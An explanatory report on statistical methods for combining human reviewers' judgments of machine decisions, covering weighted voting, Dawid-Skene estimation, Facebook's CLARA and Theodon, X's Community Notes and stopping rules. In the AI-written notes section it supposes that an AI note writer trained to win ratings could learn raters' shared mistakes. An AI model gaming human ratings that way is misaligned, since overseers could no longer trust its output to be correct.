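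Reviewers who know the voting rule might also change their answers. If one flag is enough to block a payment, a reviewer's flag affects the outcome only when both colleagues approve. A payment with one flag and two approvals has a 4.2 percent chance of being wrong, so a reviewer who reasoned this way might approve a payment that looked suspicious. If everyone did the same, nobody would flag anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar puzzle for jurors, but notes that people may not reason this way or may want to vote honestly. It also mentions that members of a large group may feel less responsible and make less effort. A controller can reduce the risk that reviewers change their answers to suit the rule by asking only what they think of the payment, without telling them how many flags will block it.

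### What a two-to-one vote means

Out of 1,000 payments, about 63 receive exactly two flags from the three reviewers. Of these, 38.4 are wrong and 24.3 are right, so a payment with two flags has a 39 percent chance of being right. When all three reviewers flag a payment, that chance is under 2 percent. The majority rule blocks both groups, and nearly all the right payments it blocks have only two flags.

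The two-to-one vote is weak evidence of an error, partly because the approval cancels most of one flag and partly because right payments are nine times as common as wrong ones to begin with. The three answers multiply the odds of an error by 8 × 8 × 2/9, or about 14. If only 1 percent of payments were wrong, the same vote would leave an 87 percent chance that the payment was right.

Blocking is still cheaper in the example, since letting such payments through would cost 61 each on average, while blocking them costs 3.9. But the company shouldn't treat the vote as proof of an error, for instance by accusing the supplier of fraud.

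A close vote is no more informative in a larger group. If reviewers are equally good at recognising right and wrong decisions, each approval cancels one flag, and only the margin matters. The majority of 11 reviewers who are each 70 percent accurate is right 92 percent of the time on average. But if both options were equally likely beforehand, a six-to-five majority is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single reviewer. A controller should therefore store the vote count as well as the verdict.

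### Weighted votes

Majority voting can waste the skill of a good reviewer. If a specialist is right 90 percent of the time and four generalists are each right 70 percent of the time, a plain majority of the five is right 89 percent of the time, slightly less often than the specialist alone. This assumes that each reviewer is as good at recognising right decisions as wrong ones.

The best weights follow from Bayes' rule. A flag from a reviewer with accuracy p multiplies the odds of an error by p ÷ (1 − p), and an approval divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

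log odds after the votes = log odds before + weights of those who flag − weights of those who approve

weight of a reviewer = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If the machine's decisions are wrong as often as they are right, and accepting an error is as bad as rejecting a correct decision, the controller should choose the answer with the greater total weight. When the votes are independent, that answer is always the more probable one, so no other way of combining them can be right more often. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived this rule in the early 1980s.

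A reviewer who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that their approval counts as evidence of an error. The specialist has a weight of 2.20 and each generalist 0.85. Three generalists (2.54) can't outvote the specialist and the remaining generalist (3.04), but all four together (3.39) can outvote the specialist. The weighted vote is therefore right if the specialist is right and at least one generalist agrees, or if the specialist is wrong and all four generalists are right:

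0.9 × (1 − 0.3⁴) + 0.1 × 0.7⁴ = 0.917

This is 2.7 percentage points better than the plain majority. The payments reviewers recognise right payments better than wrong ones, so their flags and approvals need separate weights. The total starts at ln(1/9) = −2.20, each flag adds ln 8 = 2.08 and each approval subtracts ln 4.5 = 1.50. Two flags and one approval bring the total to 0.46, which corresponds to the same 61 percent chance of an error as before.

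Weighting votes helps only if the estimates of the reviewers' accuracy are about right. Suppose the specialist is actually right only 70 percent of the time, like the other four reviewers. The weighted vote, which follows the specialist unless all four others disagree, is then right 77 percent of the time, while a plain majority vote is right 84 percent of the time. This 7-point loss is more than twice the gain from using the correct weights.

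Such mistakes are easy to make with little data. If five reviewers all have 70 percent accuracy and each answers ten test items, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right and looks like a specialist. Anyone who gets all ten right would receive an infinite weight unless the controller adjusts the estimate.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which plain majority voting was surprisingly hard to beat consistently, even with more sophisticated weighting. The paper explains that a majority vote has no weights to estimate, so there is no risk of overfitting, which here would mean basing the weights on chance patterns in a small sample.

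*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) argues that models which estimate each rater's detection and false-alarm rates outperform majority voting. In one of its datasets, the same five dentists checked thousands of dental X-rays for early tooth decay. The dentists varied greatly in how often they reported decay, so counting their votes equally ignores a known difference between them.

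These positions are compatible if the right choice depends on how much data there is about each reviewer. A company with thousands of answers per reviewer can set fairly precise weights, while one with ten test items per reviewer would do better to count votes equally. A company in between can reserve extra weight for reviewers whose advantage in accuracy is large and well established.

### How reCAPTCHA combined people and software

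One of the largest voting systems of this kind checked text-recognition software. Websites use tests called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated programs, usually by asking visitors to type distorted characters. Around 2007, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began using words from scanned books and newspapers instead, so that visitors would correct the software's mistakes. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) reported that after a year of use, more than 40,000 websites had adopted the system and visitors had deciphered over 440 million words.

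Two text-recognition programs first read each page. If their readings of a word differed, or if the word wasn't in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious and showed it to visitors next to a control word whose spelling was already on record. The system counted a visitor's answer for the suspicious word only if the visitor got the control word right.

Each person's answer counted as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote, and the system accepted a spelling once it had at least 2.5 votes. Two people and one program giving the same spelling were therefore enough. If the first three people gave the same spelling but neither program did, that spelling won, and the word became a control word for other visitors. When people disagreed, the system showed the word to more of them and chose the spelling with the most votes. It discarded a word as unreadable if six people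 rejected it before any spelling had won.

Two human answers settled 67.87 percent of the words, and three settled another 17.86 percent. Only 4.06 percent, including the unreadable words, needed six or more. Most words needed few answers partly because people typed the word themselves, and two people who misread a word will often type different things.

To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles, containing 24,080 words in all, from five years between 1860 and 1970. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors, an accuracy of 99.1 percent, while a standard text-recognition program made 3,976 errors, an accuracy of 83.5 percent. The professionals' transcriptions contained 189 errors before the researchers corrected them. The 99.1 percent covers all the words, most of which no visitor had to read. It also includes a final step that corrected predictable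 human mistakes, which voting alone would not have removed because many people made the same ones.

von Ahn and colleagues found that the exact weights made little difference to accuracy as long as people counted for more than programs. This fits the case for simple rules, since a rough ranking of the voters captured most of the benefit. The most common remaining errors came from the way the programs had divided the page into words. Sometimes both programs missed a word entirely, so no visitor ever saw it. More votes per word would not have helped with these errors.

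### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database, before the user acts on it. Under Article 14(5), they must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the match must be "separately verified and confirmed", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider must build measures into the system to ensure this, or specify measures for the user to put in place. Exemptions can apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

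An introductory passage of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the same passage, automatic entries in the system's logs can be enough to record the two checks.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set the start date of 2 December 2027. The Act applies to systems on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

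In voting terms, this is a hierarchy of two people, so one refusal should block the match. A hierarchy is a reasonable choice where acting on a false match could do serious harm, but the remaining error probability depends on how many of the matches are false to begin with. If a camera scans 100,000 people, correctly matches all ten who are on a watch list and wrongly matches 100 others, about 91 percent of its matches are false. Two independent reviewers who each reject 80 percent of the false matches and 10 percent of the true ones would together confirm, on average, four false matches and 8.1 true ones. A third of the confirmed matches would still be false, compared with an error probability of 0.55 percent after two approvals in the payments example.

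The result is worse when reviewers make the same errors. If ten of the 100 false matches are lookalikes whom nobody can tell apart in the picture, and the average detection rate stays at 80 percent, the two reviewers confirm 11.1 false matches, and 58 percent of the confirmed matches are false. Two people who look at the same blurred image can meet the requirement to check it "separately" even though they rely on the same evidence. They also see the machine's answer, since their task is to confirm it. The Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not prevent it.

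Article 14(5) also doesn't specify what happens when one person confirms a match and the other refuses. Read literally, it would allow the organisation to ask a third person and act on two confirmations out of three. The decision would then be a majority vote, and in the camera example without the lookalikes, 10.4 false matches would get through instead of four. An organisation that wants the stricter protection has to make the first refusal final or require new evidence before anyone asks a third person.

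## Estimating how reliable each reviewer is

Bayes' rule and weighted voting require each reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates. A controller can estimate these with test items whose answers are known, or by comparing each reviewer's answers with those of colleagues who checked the same cases. Test items take a lot of work to prepare and may not resemble real cases. Comparing answers requires no extra reviews if several people check each case anyway, but if most of them make the same mistake, the controller will accept it as the correct answer.

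### Test items

Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, describe a web search company whose trained judges rated how well web pages answered search queries, on a five-point scale from bad to perfect. Even two ratings per page would have cost too much, so normally only one judge rated each page. To monitor the judges, the company secretly mixed test pages into their regular work. A "super-judge", who was supposed to understand the guidelines best, supplied the right answers for these pages. One set of 48 test pages drew 6,008 ratings from 148 judges.

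The company had only a few super-judges and therefore few test items, which makes the estimates imprecise. The usual measure of this imprecision is the standard error:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of test items)

Suppose a payments reviewer has caught 16 of 20 wrong test payments. The estimated detection rate is 80 percent with a standard error of 9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 62 to 98 percent. After one approval from this reviewer, the error probability could be from 0.25 to 4.5 percent. If the reviewer had caught 80 of 100 wrong test payments, the plausible range for the detection rate would narrow to 72 to 88 percent.

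Only wrong test items help to measure the detection rate. If one in ten past payments was wrong, a company that draws its test items from them at random needs about 1,000 to get 100 wrong ones. It can plant errors instead, but these may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The search company chose hard pages to bring out the differences between judges, so the scores probably understated how well the judges rated ordinary pages. Reviewers who recognise a test item may also take more care over it.

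When a reviewer has seen only a few test items, the controller can pull the estimate towards the group's average by adding some imaginary items to the reviewer's record. If the average detection rate is 80 percent and the controller adds ten imaginary items, the formula is:

estimated detection rate = (errors caught + 8) ÷ (wrong test items + 10)

Adding ten imaginary errors, eight of them caught, to each reviewer's record pulls the estimates toward 80 percent, which statisticians call shrinkage. A reviewer who caught all ten real errors gets an estimate of 90 percent instead of 100, and one who caught five of the ten gets 65 percent instead of 50. The imaginary errors affect the estimate less as real ones accumulate.

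### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene, who were studying errors in patient records, introduced the standard method for estimating reliability without test items in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The controller has neither the correct answers nor the reviewers' error rates, so it starts with a rough guess about which cases are wrong. It estimates each reviewer's rates by counting their errors against that guess, then uses those rates and Bayes' rule to work out which cases are probably wrong. It repeats the two calculations until the estimates settle.

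The model has two sets of unknowns. The base rates are the shares of cases that truly belong to each category, such as right and wrong. Each reviewer also has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true category. With two categories, it contains just the detection and false-alarm rates and their complements:

| True state of the case | Chance of a flag | Chance of an approval |
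|---|---|---|
| Wrong | detection rate | 1 − detection rate |
| Right | false-alarm rate | 1 − false-alarm rate |

The model assumes that reviewers err independently once the true category is fixed. The likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the answers that the reviewers actually gave, is then, for one case:

likelihood of a case = sum over categories k of [base rate of k × product over reviewers of (chance of that reviewer's answer if the truth is k)]

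The product covers only the reviewers who answered that case. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the cases gives the likelihood of the whole data set, and the aim is to find the base rates and confusion matrices that make it as large as possible. The method for doing this, expectation-maximisation or EM, repeats two steps:

- **Expectation step.** For each case, use Bayes' rule with the current rates to calculate the chance of each category. This is the term for that category in the sum above, divided by the whole sum.
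- **Maximisation step.** Recalculate the rates by counting, with each case counted in proportion to those chances. The base rate of category k is its average chance over all cases. A reviewer's chance of giving answer t when the truth is k is the total chance of k over the cases where they answered t, divided by the total chance of k over all the cases they reviewed.

Each round either raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, which is why Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". The method can still settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the starting guess matters.

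### One round by hand

Suppose three reviewers check five payments. The starting guess for the chance that a payment is wrong is the share of reviewers who flagged it.

| Payment | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Starting guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | approve | 67% | 94% |
| 2 | approve | approve | approve | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | approve | approve | flag | 33% | 12% |
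| 4 | flag | flag | flag | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | approve | approve | flag | 33% | 12% |

The starting guesses add up to 7/3 wrong payments and 8/3 right ones, so the base error rate is 7/3 out of five, or 47 percent. Reviewer A flagged payments 1 and 4, which together count as 5/3 wrong payments and 1/3 of a right one. A's detection rate is therefore 5/3 ÷ 7/3 = 71 percent, and A's false-alarm rate is 1/3 ÷ 8/3 = 12.5 percent. Reviewer B gave the same answers, so B's rates are the same. Reviewer C flagged payments 3, 4 and 5, which count as 5/3 wrong payments and 4/3 right ones. C's detection rate is also 71 percent, but C's false-alarm rate is 50 percent.

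These rates now go into Bayes' rule. For payment 1, which A and B flagged and C approved, the odds of an error are:

7/8 × (5/7 ÷ 1/8)² × (2/7 ÷ 1/2) = 16.3

This is a probability of 94 percent. The probability for payment 3, which only C flagged, drops from 33 to 12 percent because C's flags now count for little. Majority voting would give the same five verdicts but would not produce these probabilities or show that C is the least reliable.

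However, five payments are far too few to estimate reliability, as the next round shows. C's detection rate falls to 55 percent and the false-alarm rate rises to 64 percent, so a flag from C now counts as slight evidence that a payment is *right*. After more rounds, A and B appear perfect, and the estimated probability that each payment is wrong reaches 0 or 100 percent, based on only 15 answers.

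### When the model fails

The answers in the table would look the same if C were a specialist and A and B were trainees who had learned the same wrong rule. The model would rate the trainees as perfect and the specialist as worse than random guessing. It measures how closely each reviewer agrees with the group, so it cannot detect a mistake that most of the group shares.

Adding a few test items can help. In the expectation step, the controller fixes the probability of each test item at 0 or 100 percent and estimates the others as usual. Suppose payment 3 was a test item that the company knew to be wrong. If the reviewers gave the same answers on payment 5 as on payment 3, the first round then puts the probability that payment 5 is wrong at 50 percent instead of 12.

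Test items also show the controller which category is which. Han and colleagues point out that the likelihood has two peaks. At one, reviewers are mostly right. At the other, the categories are swapped and reviewers are consistently wrong. Han and colleagues rule out the second peak by requiring each reviewer's detection rate to exceed their false-alarm rate. This is sensible for honest and competent reviewers, but it means the model cannot identify a reviewer who is usually wrong.

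Another weakness is that the model needs answers from more than two reviewers. If the same two reviewers check every case, their answers can form four patterns, but only three of the frequencies are independent because all four sum to one. The model has five unknowns (the base error rate and two rates per reviewer), so many different sets of rates fit the data equally well. Three reviewers produce seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the rates but not to test whether the reviewers err independently.

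More answer categories make this worse. At the search company, with 148 judges and a five-point scale, the model has to estimate 2,964 unknowns from 6,008 ratings. As Liu and Wang reduced the number of ratings per page, the model's accuracy fell more than that of any other method they tried. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) also lists three or fewer labels per item as a hard case for such methods.

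Liu and Wang therefore applied shrinkage to the confusion matrices. With no earlier information about the judges, this improved version only slightly outperformed majority voting, perhaps because well-trained judges tend to agree. When it used confusion matrices estimated from earlier pages, it clearly beat the other methods. A controller should therefore keep its estimates from one batch of cases to the next.

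The model also assumes that all wrong cases are equally hard to catch. Suppose each reviewer detects 95 percent of one half of the wrong payments and 65 percent of the other half. The average is still 80 percent, but three reviewers in a row miss 2.2 percent of wrong payments instead of 0.8 percent. After three approvals, the error probability is 0.33 percent, nearly three times the model's estimate.

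Han and colleagues tested this assumption by generating artificial answers from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. For both dental X-rays and pairs of sentences, the Dawid-Skene model could not reproduce the pattern of votes. Their alternative gives each case its own difficulty:

chance of a right answer = g + (1 − g) × logistic(s × (ability − difficulty))

The logistic function turns log odds into a probability, g is the chance of guessing right, and s measures how sharply the case separates good reviewers from poor ones. If g is 0 and s is 1, a reviewer with an ability of 1.39 has an 80 percent chance of catching an error in a case of difficulty 0, and a 50 percent chance in a case of difficulty 1.39. Only models that included difficulty and kept the two kinds of accuracy separate passed the tests. But these models have even more unknowns, which is a problem when each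 case gets only two or three answers.

### CLARA

Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe *CLARA*, the system Facebook built to combine the answers of thousands of reviewers checking posts against its rules. Like the Dawid-Skene model, CLARA estimates the base rates, a confusion matrix for each reviewer and the true category of each item. It also estimates how the scores of machine-learning models are distributed in each category, so that a score can be used like the answer of an "artificial reviewer". For example, if scores near 0.9 are four times as common among posts that break the rules as among the rest, such a score multiplies the odds of a violation by four.

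CLARA uses collapsed Gibbs sampling, which tries out many plausible sets of answers, whereas EM gives a single best estimate of each rate. The program first assigns every item a provisional category. It then goes through the items one at a time, calculates the probability of each category from the other items' provisional categories, and draws a new category at random using those probabilities. After thousands of passes, an item's probability of being a violation is the share of passes in which the program labelled it as one. "Collapsed" means that the program calculates the rates from the current counts instead of drawing them at random too.

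In the example with five payments, suppose the program has provisionally labelled payment 4 as wrong and payments 2, 3 and 5 as right, and is redrawing the label for payment 1. If it adds one imaginary case of each kind to every count, the odds of an error before any answers are 1 to 2. A and B each have an estimated detection rate of 2/3 and a false-alarm rate of 1/5, while C's rates are 2/3 and 3/5. A and B flagged payment 1 and C approved it, so it has an 82 percent chance of being wrong, and the program labels it wrong with that probability. Because the program keeps redrawing the labels, the final probabilities reflect uncertainty about the reviewers as well as the payments.

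According to Facebook, one of CLARA's main uses was deciding when to ask for another review. It did so only when its confidence in the current answer was too low, which saved up to 20 percent of reviews compared with majority voting in one live deployment. The significance of that saving depends on the voting procedure CLARA replaced. In the payments example, simply skipping the third review whenever the first two reviewers agree saves 27 percent compared with always asking three. The published curve of accuracy against the number of reviews is based on simulated mistakes, because the true answers for real posts are rarely available.

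### Theodon

CLARA gave each reviewer a fixed confusion matrix, but Facebook had noticed that people's mistakes often depended on how difficult the case was, which the machine score could partly reveal. Its successor, Theodon, uses the score to account for this. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, describe a model in which the base rate and each reviewer's two accuracy rates are all functions of the score *s*:

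odds after the answers = odds at score *s* × likelihood ratio of each answer at score *s*

Theodon estimates these functions with Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves without deciding their shape in advance. Where a reviewer has given few answers, the curve stays close to a default of 80 percent accuracy.

Suppose a program also gives each payment in the example a risk score. Among low-scoring payments, 2 percent are wrong, and reviewers have a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Among high-scoring payments, 40 percent are wrong, and reviewers have a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. The probability that a low-scoring payment is wrong falls to 0.9 percent if one reviewer approves it and rises to 20 percent if one reviewer flags it. For a high-scoring payment, it falls to 7.7 percent after one approval and rises to 75 percent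 after one flag.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Theodon on 4,999 sentences from film reviews that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as positive or negative. The ranking score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every truly positive sentence above every negative one. The calibration gap is the average difference between the predicted probability and the share of sentences that were truly positive.

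| Method | Ranking score, 3 labels per sentence | Ranking score, 9 labels | Calibration gap, 3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.893 | 0.915 | 13.6 points |
| Dawid-Skene type, without machine score | 0.928 | 0.954 | 9.5 points |
| Only the base rate varies with the score | 0.960 | 0.972 | 8.1 points |
| Theodon | 0.965 | 0.977 | 6.6 points |

Theodon did better with three labels per sentence than the Dawid-Skene-type model did with nine. Most of the improvement in ranking came from letting the base rate depend on the score. Letting reviewers' accuracy also depend on the score added only half a percentage point to the ranking result, but it helped more with calibration. On a smaller set of 700 music clips, the same change added about one point to the ranking score and did not improve calibration. A company with a useful risk score could therefore start by giving each range of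 scores its own base error rate, which is much simpler than building Theodon.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, used Theodon mainly to measure how much content broke its rules and how accurate its reviewers were. In simulations modelled on Meta's data, Theodon's uncertainty ranges contained the true values much more often than those of its closest rival, according to the company's paper *Modeling contextual uncertainty in crowdsourcing using Gaussian processes*. In 2025 Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and also turned to ordinary users, adopting X's rating system.

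### Community Notes

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system, Community Notes, began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84 percent helpful ratings to appear. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this with a model that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree:

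predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The average tendency to rate notes as helpful is μ, and i_u is how much more lenient the rater is than average. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If they have the same sign, the rater will probably like the note. The note's helpfulness, i_n, is whatever these terms leave unexplained. The program estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without labels for which side a rater is on. It uses only one viewpoint scale to avoid overfitting, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

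Suppose all raters are equally lenient, with μ + i_u = 0.3, and have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. On each side, 80 percent of raters rate the first note "helpful", so its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0. Everyone on one side and 20 percent of the other rate the second note "helpful". The average of the two sides is 0.6, so its helpfulness is 0.3, and its viewpoint is 0.4. If 90 percent of the second note's raters come from the side that favors it, 92 percent of its ratings are "helpful". The new rule publishes only the first note, whereas the old rule would have published only the second.

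To fit the model, the program looks for the values that minimise:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two terms penalise large values. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the program tends to attribute praise to a shared viewpoint where it can. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note appears publicly if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets further conditions. Notes that the system neither publishes nor rejects have the status "Needs More Ratings".

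The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

helpfulness score = average helpfulness × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 8.97)

A note with ten ratings needs an average helpfulness of 0.76 to reach 0.40, and one with 100 ratings needs 0.44. The first note in the example, with an average of 0.5, needs 36 ratings. This stricter standard for notes with few ratings protects against flukes and small organised groups, but many notes never get enough ratings. Of 529,847 notes that met every condition except the 0.40 threshold, about a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they had. Most of the older notes in this group received no more eligible ratings after the third day. X publishes about 9 percent of all notes, on average 26 hours after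 the post. Laprevotte adds that Meta's version publishes 6 percent, and that Meta considered the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend it to more countries.

This model estimates each rater's leniency and viewpoint, but not how often they are right. A careful rater and a careless one with the same viewpoint therefore have the same influence on a note's score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes to change this by also estimating each rater's quality. A company could use the viewpoint idea where reviewers' mistakes follow a known divide. For instance, sales staff may approve too many refunds and auditors too few, so agreement between a salesperson and an auditor would be stronger evidence than agreement between two salespeople or two auditors. This approach would not help with errors that both groups make.

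### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write Community Notes on X, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour, which makes Community Notes a large working example of people checking what a machine proposes.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the system, reports that the number of published notes per day rose by 86 percent in the first year. In June 2026 the team's own AI writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones, while using only 22 percent of the ratings. It saves ratings partly by deleting notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three or four ratings. Of the posts with a published note, 42 percent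 had notes only from AI writers and 30 percent only from people.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. But the AI could write about a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so its notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Raters across the political spectrum also tended to prefer the AI notes, though the advantage was smallest on the right.

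These results show that people with different views find the AI's notes helpful, but they don't directly show that the notes are correct. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that found 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate, but it predates AI writers. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5 to 20 percent of raters could stop targeted notes from appearing. An AI writer trained to win good ratings could also learn what raters like, including any mistakes they share.

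### Asking reviewers how sure they are

A flag from a reviewer who is certain should count for more than one from a reviewer who is guessing. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, tested how much knowing a reviewer's certainty adds. They asked 376 people to judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, by clicking on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and compared several ways of combining the 451,200 answers.

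| How the answers were combined | Accuracy | Ratings per claim | Claims with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 62% | 1 | none |
| Majority vote | about 70% | 10 or more | none |
| Average of the probabilities | 75% | 100 | none |
| Average of the log odds | 77% | 50 or more | none |
| Average of the log odds, corrected for each person | 82% | 50 or more | 600 |
| EM with a model of each person's ratings | 83% | 50 or more | none |

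Averaging log odds gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. If one person answers 50 percent and another 99 percent, the average probability is 74.5 percent, but averaging the log odds gives 91 percent. That works only if confident people are usually right, and the participants were overconfident on average. Stinson and colleagues therefore corrected each person's answers:

corrected log odds = stated log odds ÷ c − b

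Here c measures how much the person exaggerates, and b measures their bias towards answering "true". Someone with c = 2 and no bias who claims to be 90 percent sure should count as 75 percent sure. Applying one correction to everybody did not help, because people differed too much. Individual corrections improved accuracy, even with only three ratings per claim.

The EM method extends Dawid and Skene's model, replacing each person's two-by-two table with estimates of how often they give each level of confidence for true and for false claims. It did as well as the individual corrections without using known answers, and it beat the original model, which uses only yes-or-no answers. But it was also overconfident, because it assumes that people err independently. Correcting this took about 100 claims with known answers. Stated confidence may help less when reviewers check machine decisions, because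 a case seldom has 50 reviewers and the task differs from answering quiz questions.

There is a trap in applying this to cases where errors are rare. In the payments example, a reviewer who sees no evidence either way should put the chance of an error at 10 percent, the base error rate. If two reviewers both answer 10 percent and the controller simply adds their log odds, it gets 1.2 percent, because it has counted the base rate twice. It should count only how far each answer departs from the base rate:

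log odds after the answers = base log odds + sum of (each reviewer's log odds − base log odds)

A simpler option is to offer four buttons, with a "sure" and an "unsure" version of each answer. Suppose the payments reviewer is sure about 655 of the 830 approvals, including 5 of the 20 wrong ones, and unsure about the other 175, including 15 wrong ones. The error probability is 0.8 percent after a sure approval and 8.6 percent after an unsure one, instead of 2.4 percent for both. This helps the controller decide which payments need a second reviewer. But the controller has to estimate six rates per reviewer instead of two, so it needs more test items or more overlapping reviews.

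## When to stop asking and act

The controller can let the decision through, block it or request another review. The best choice depends on the harm each kind of mistake would cause, the price of a review and the chance that further answers will change the outcome, as well as the error probability.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose first that no more reviews are possible. If a payment's error probability is p, letting it through costs 100 × p on average, and blocking it costs 10 × (1 − p). Blocking is cheaper when p is above this threshold:

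threshold = cost of blocking a right decision ÷ (cost of blocking a right decision + cost of letting a wrong one through)

In the payments example, the threshold is 10 ÷ 110, or 9.1 percent. A payment with one flag and one approval has an error probability of 16.5 percent, so the controller should block it even though it is probably fine. If a wrong payment cost 50 instead of 100, the threshold would be 16.7 percent, and the controller should let the same payment through.

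The right threshold depends only on how bad it is to block a correct decision relative to letting a wrong one through. A company that blocks every decision that is more likely wrong than right is using a threshold of 50 percent, which makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad.

An unreviewed payment has a 10 percent probability of error, which is already above the threshold. Without reviewers, blocking all 1,000 payments would cost the company 9,000, slightly less than the 10,000 it would cost to execute them all.

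### What one more review is worth

Another review is worth paying for only if it could change what the controller does. Of 97 payments that each have one flag and one approval, on average 16 are wrong and 81 are right, so blocking them all costs 810, or 8.35 per payment.

A third reviewer would flag 12.8 of the wrong payments and 8.1 of the right ones. The controller would block these, at a cost of 81. The payments the third reviewer approved would have an error probability of 4.2 percent, so the controller would let them through. They would include 3.2 wrong payments, costing 320. Adding 97 for the reviews brings the total to 498, or 5.13 per payment. The third review therefore saves 3.22 per payment after its own cost.

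After a single flag, the same calculation is misleading. The error probability is 47 percent, and blocking costs 5.29. A second flag would raise the probability, and an approval would lower it only to 16.5 percent, which is still above the threshold. The controller would block the payment either way, so a second review seems to add 1 to the cost with no benefit. A controller that looks only one step ahead therefore stops asking and blocks the payment.

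But if the second reviewer approved the payment, the controller could ask a third, and in that situation a third review is well worth its price. Looking two steps ahead gives:

1 + 0.429 × 1.23 + 0.571 × 5.13 = 4.46

The second reviewer flags the payment with probability 0.429, and blocking it then costs 1.23 on average. The reviewer approves it with probability 0.571, and the controller then goes on to the third review at 5.13. Since 4.46 is less than 5.29, the controller should continue.

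The same thing happens after a first approval. Letting the payment through costs 2.41 and getting exactly one more review costs 2.46, so stopping looks slightly better. If the controller can also ask a third reviewer when the first two disagree, the cost falls to 2.08. A controller that looks only one step ahead would never ask a second reviewer about any payment in this example. The cost would then be 3,900 per 1,000 payments, the same as for a company with a single reviewer.

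*Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin, 2012) describes a crowd-labelling program that asks another person only if that person's vote could reverse the weighted majority or bring it close to a tie. The program always collects three votes before it applies this test, which makes it less likely to stop too soon.

### Planning several reviews ahead

Dynamic programming finds the best rule by working backwards. With no reviews left, the lowest cost at any error probability is the cost of blocking or of letting through, whichever is smaller. With one review left, the controller can also pay for that review and then choose. Repeating the step gives the lowest cost with two reviews left, then three, and so on:

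lowest cost now = the smallest of (cost of letting through, cost of blocking, price of a review + average lowest cost after the next answer)

For the payments example without a limit on reviews, the best rule is to keep asking while the error probability is between 1.7 and 73 percent. Both thresholds are far from 9.1 percent, where blocking a payment and letting it through have the same expected cost, because a review costs little compared with the mistakes it can prevent. The total cost is 3,176 per 1,000 payments, with about 2.5 reviews per payment.

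A much simpler rule does almost as well. If the controller stops as soon as either flags or approvals lead by two, the total is 3,187. This rule lets through 5.9 wrong payments and blocks 11 right ones. A company could put it in a written procedure and follow it without a program.

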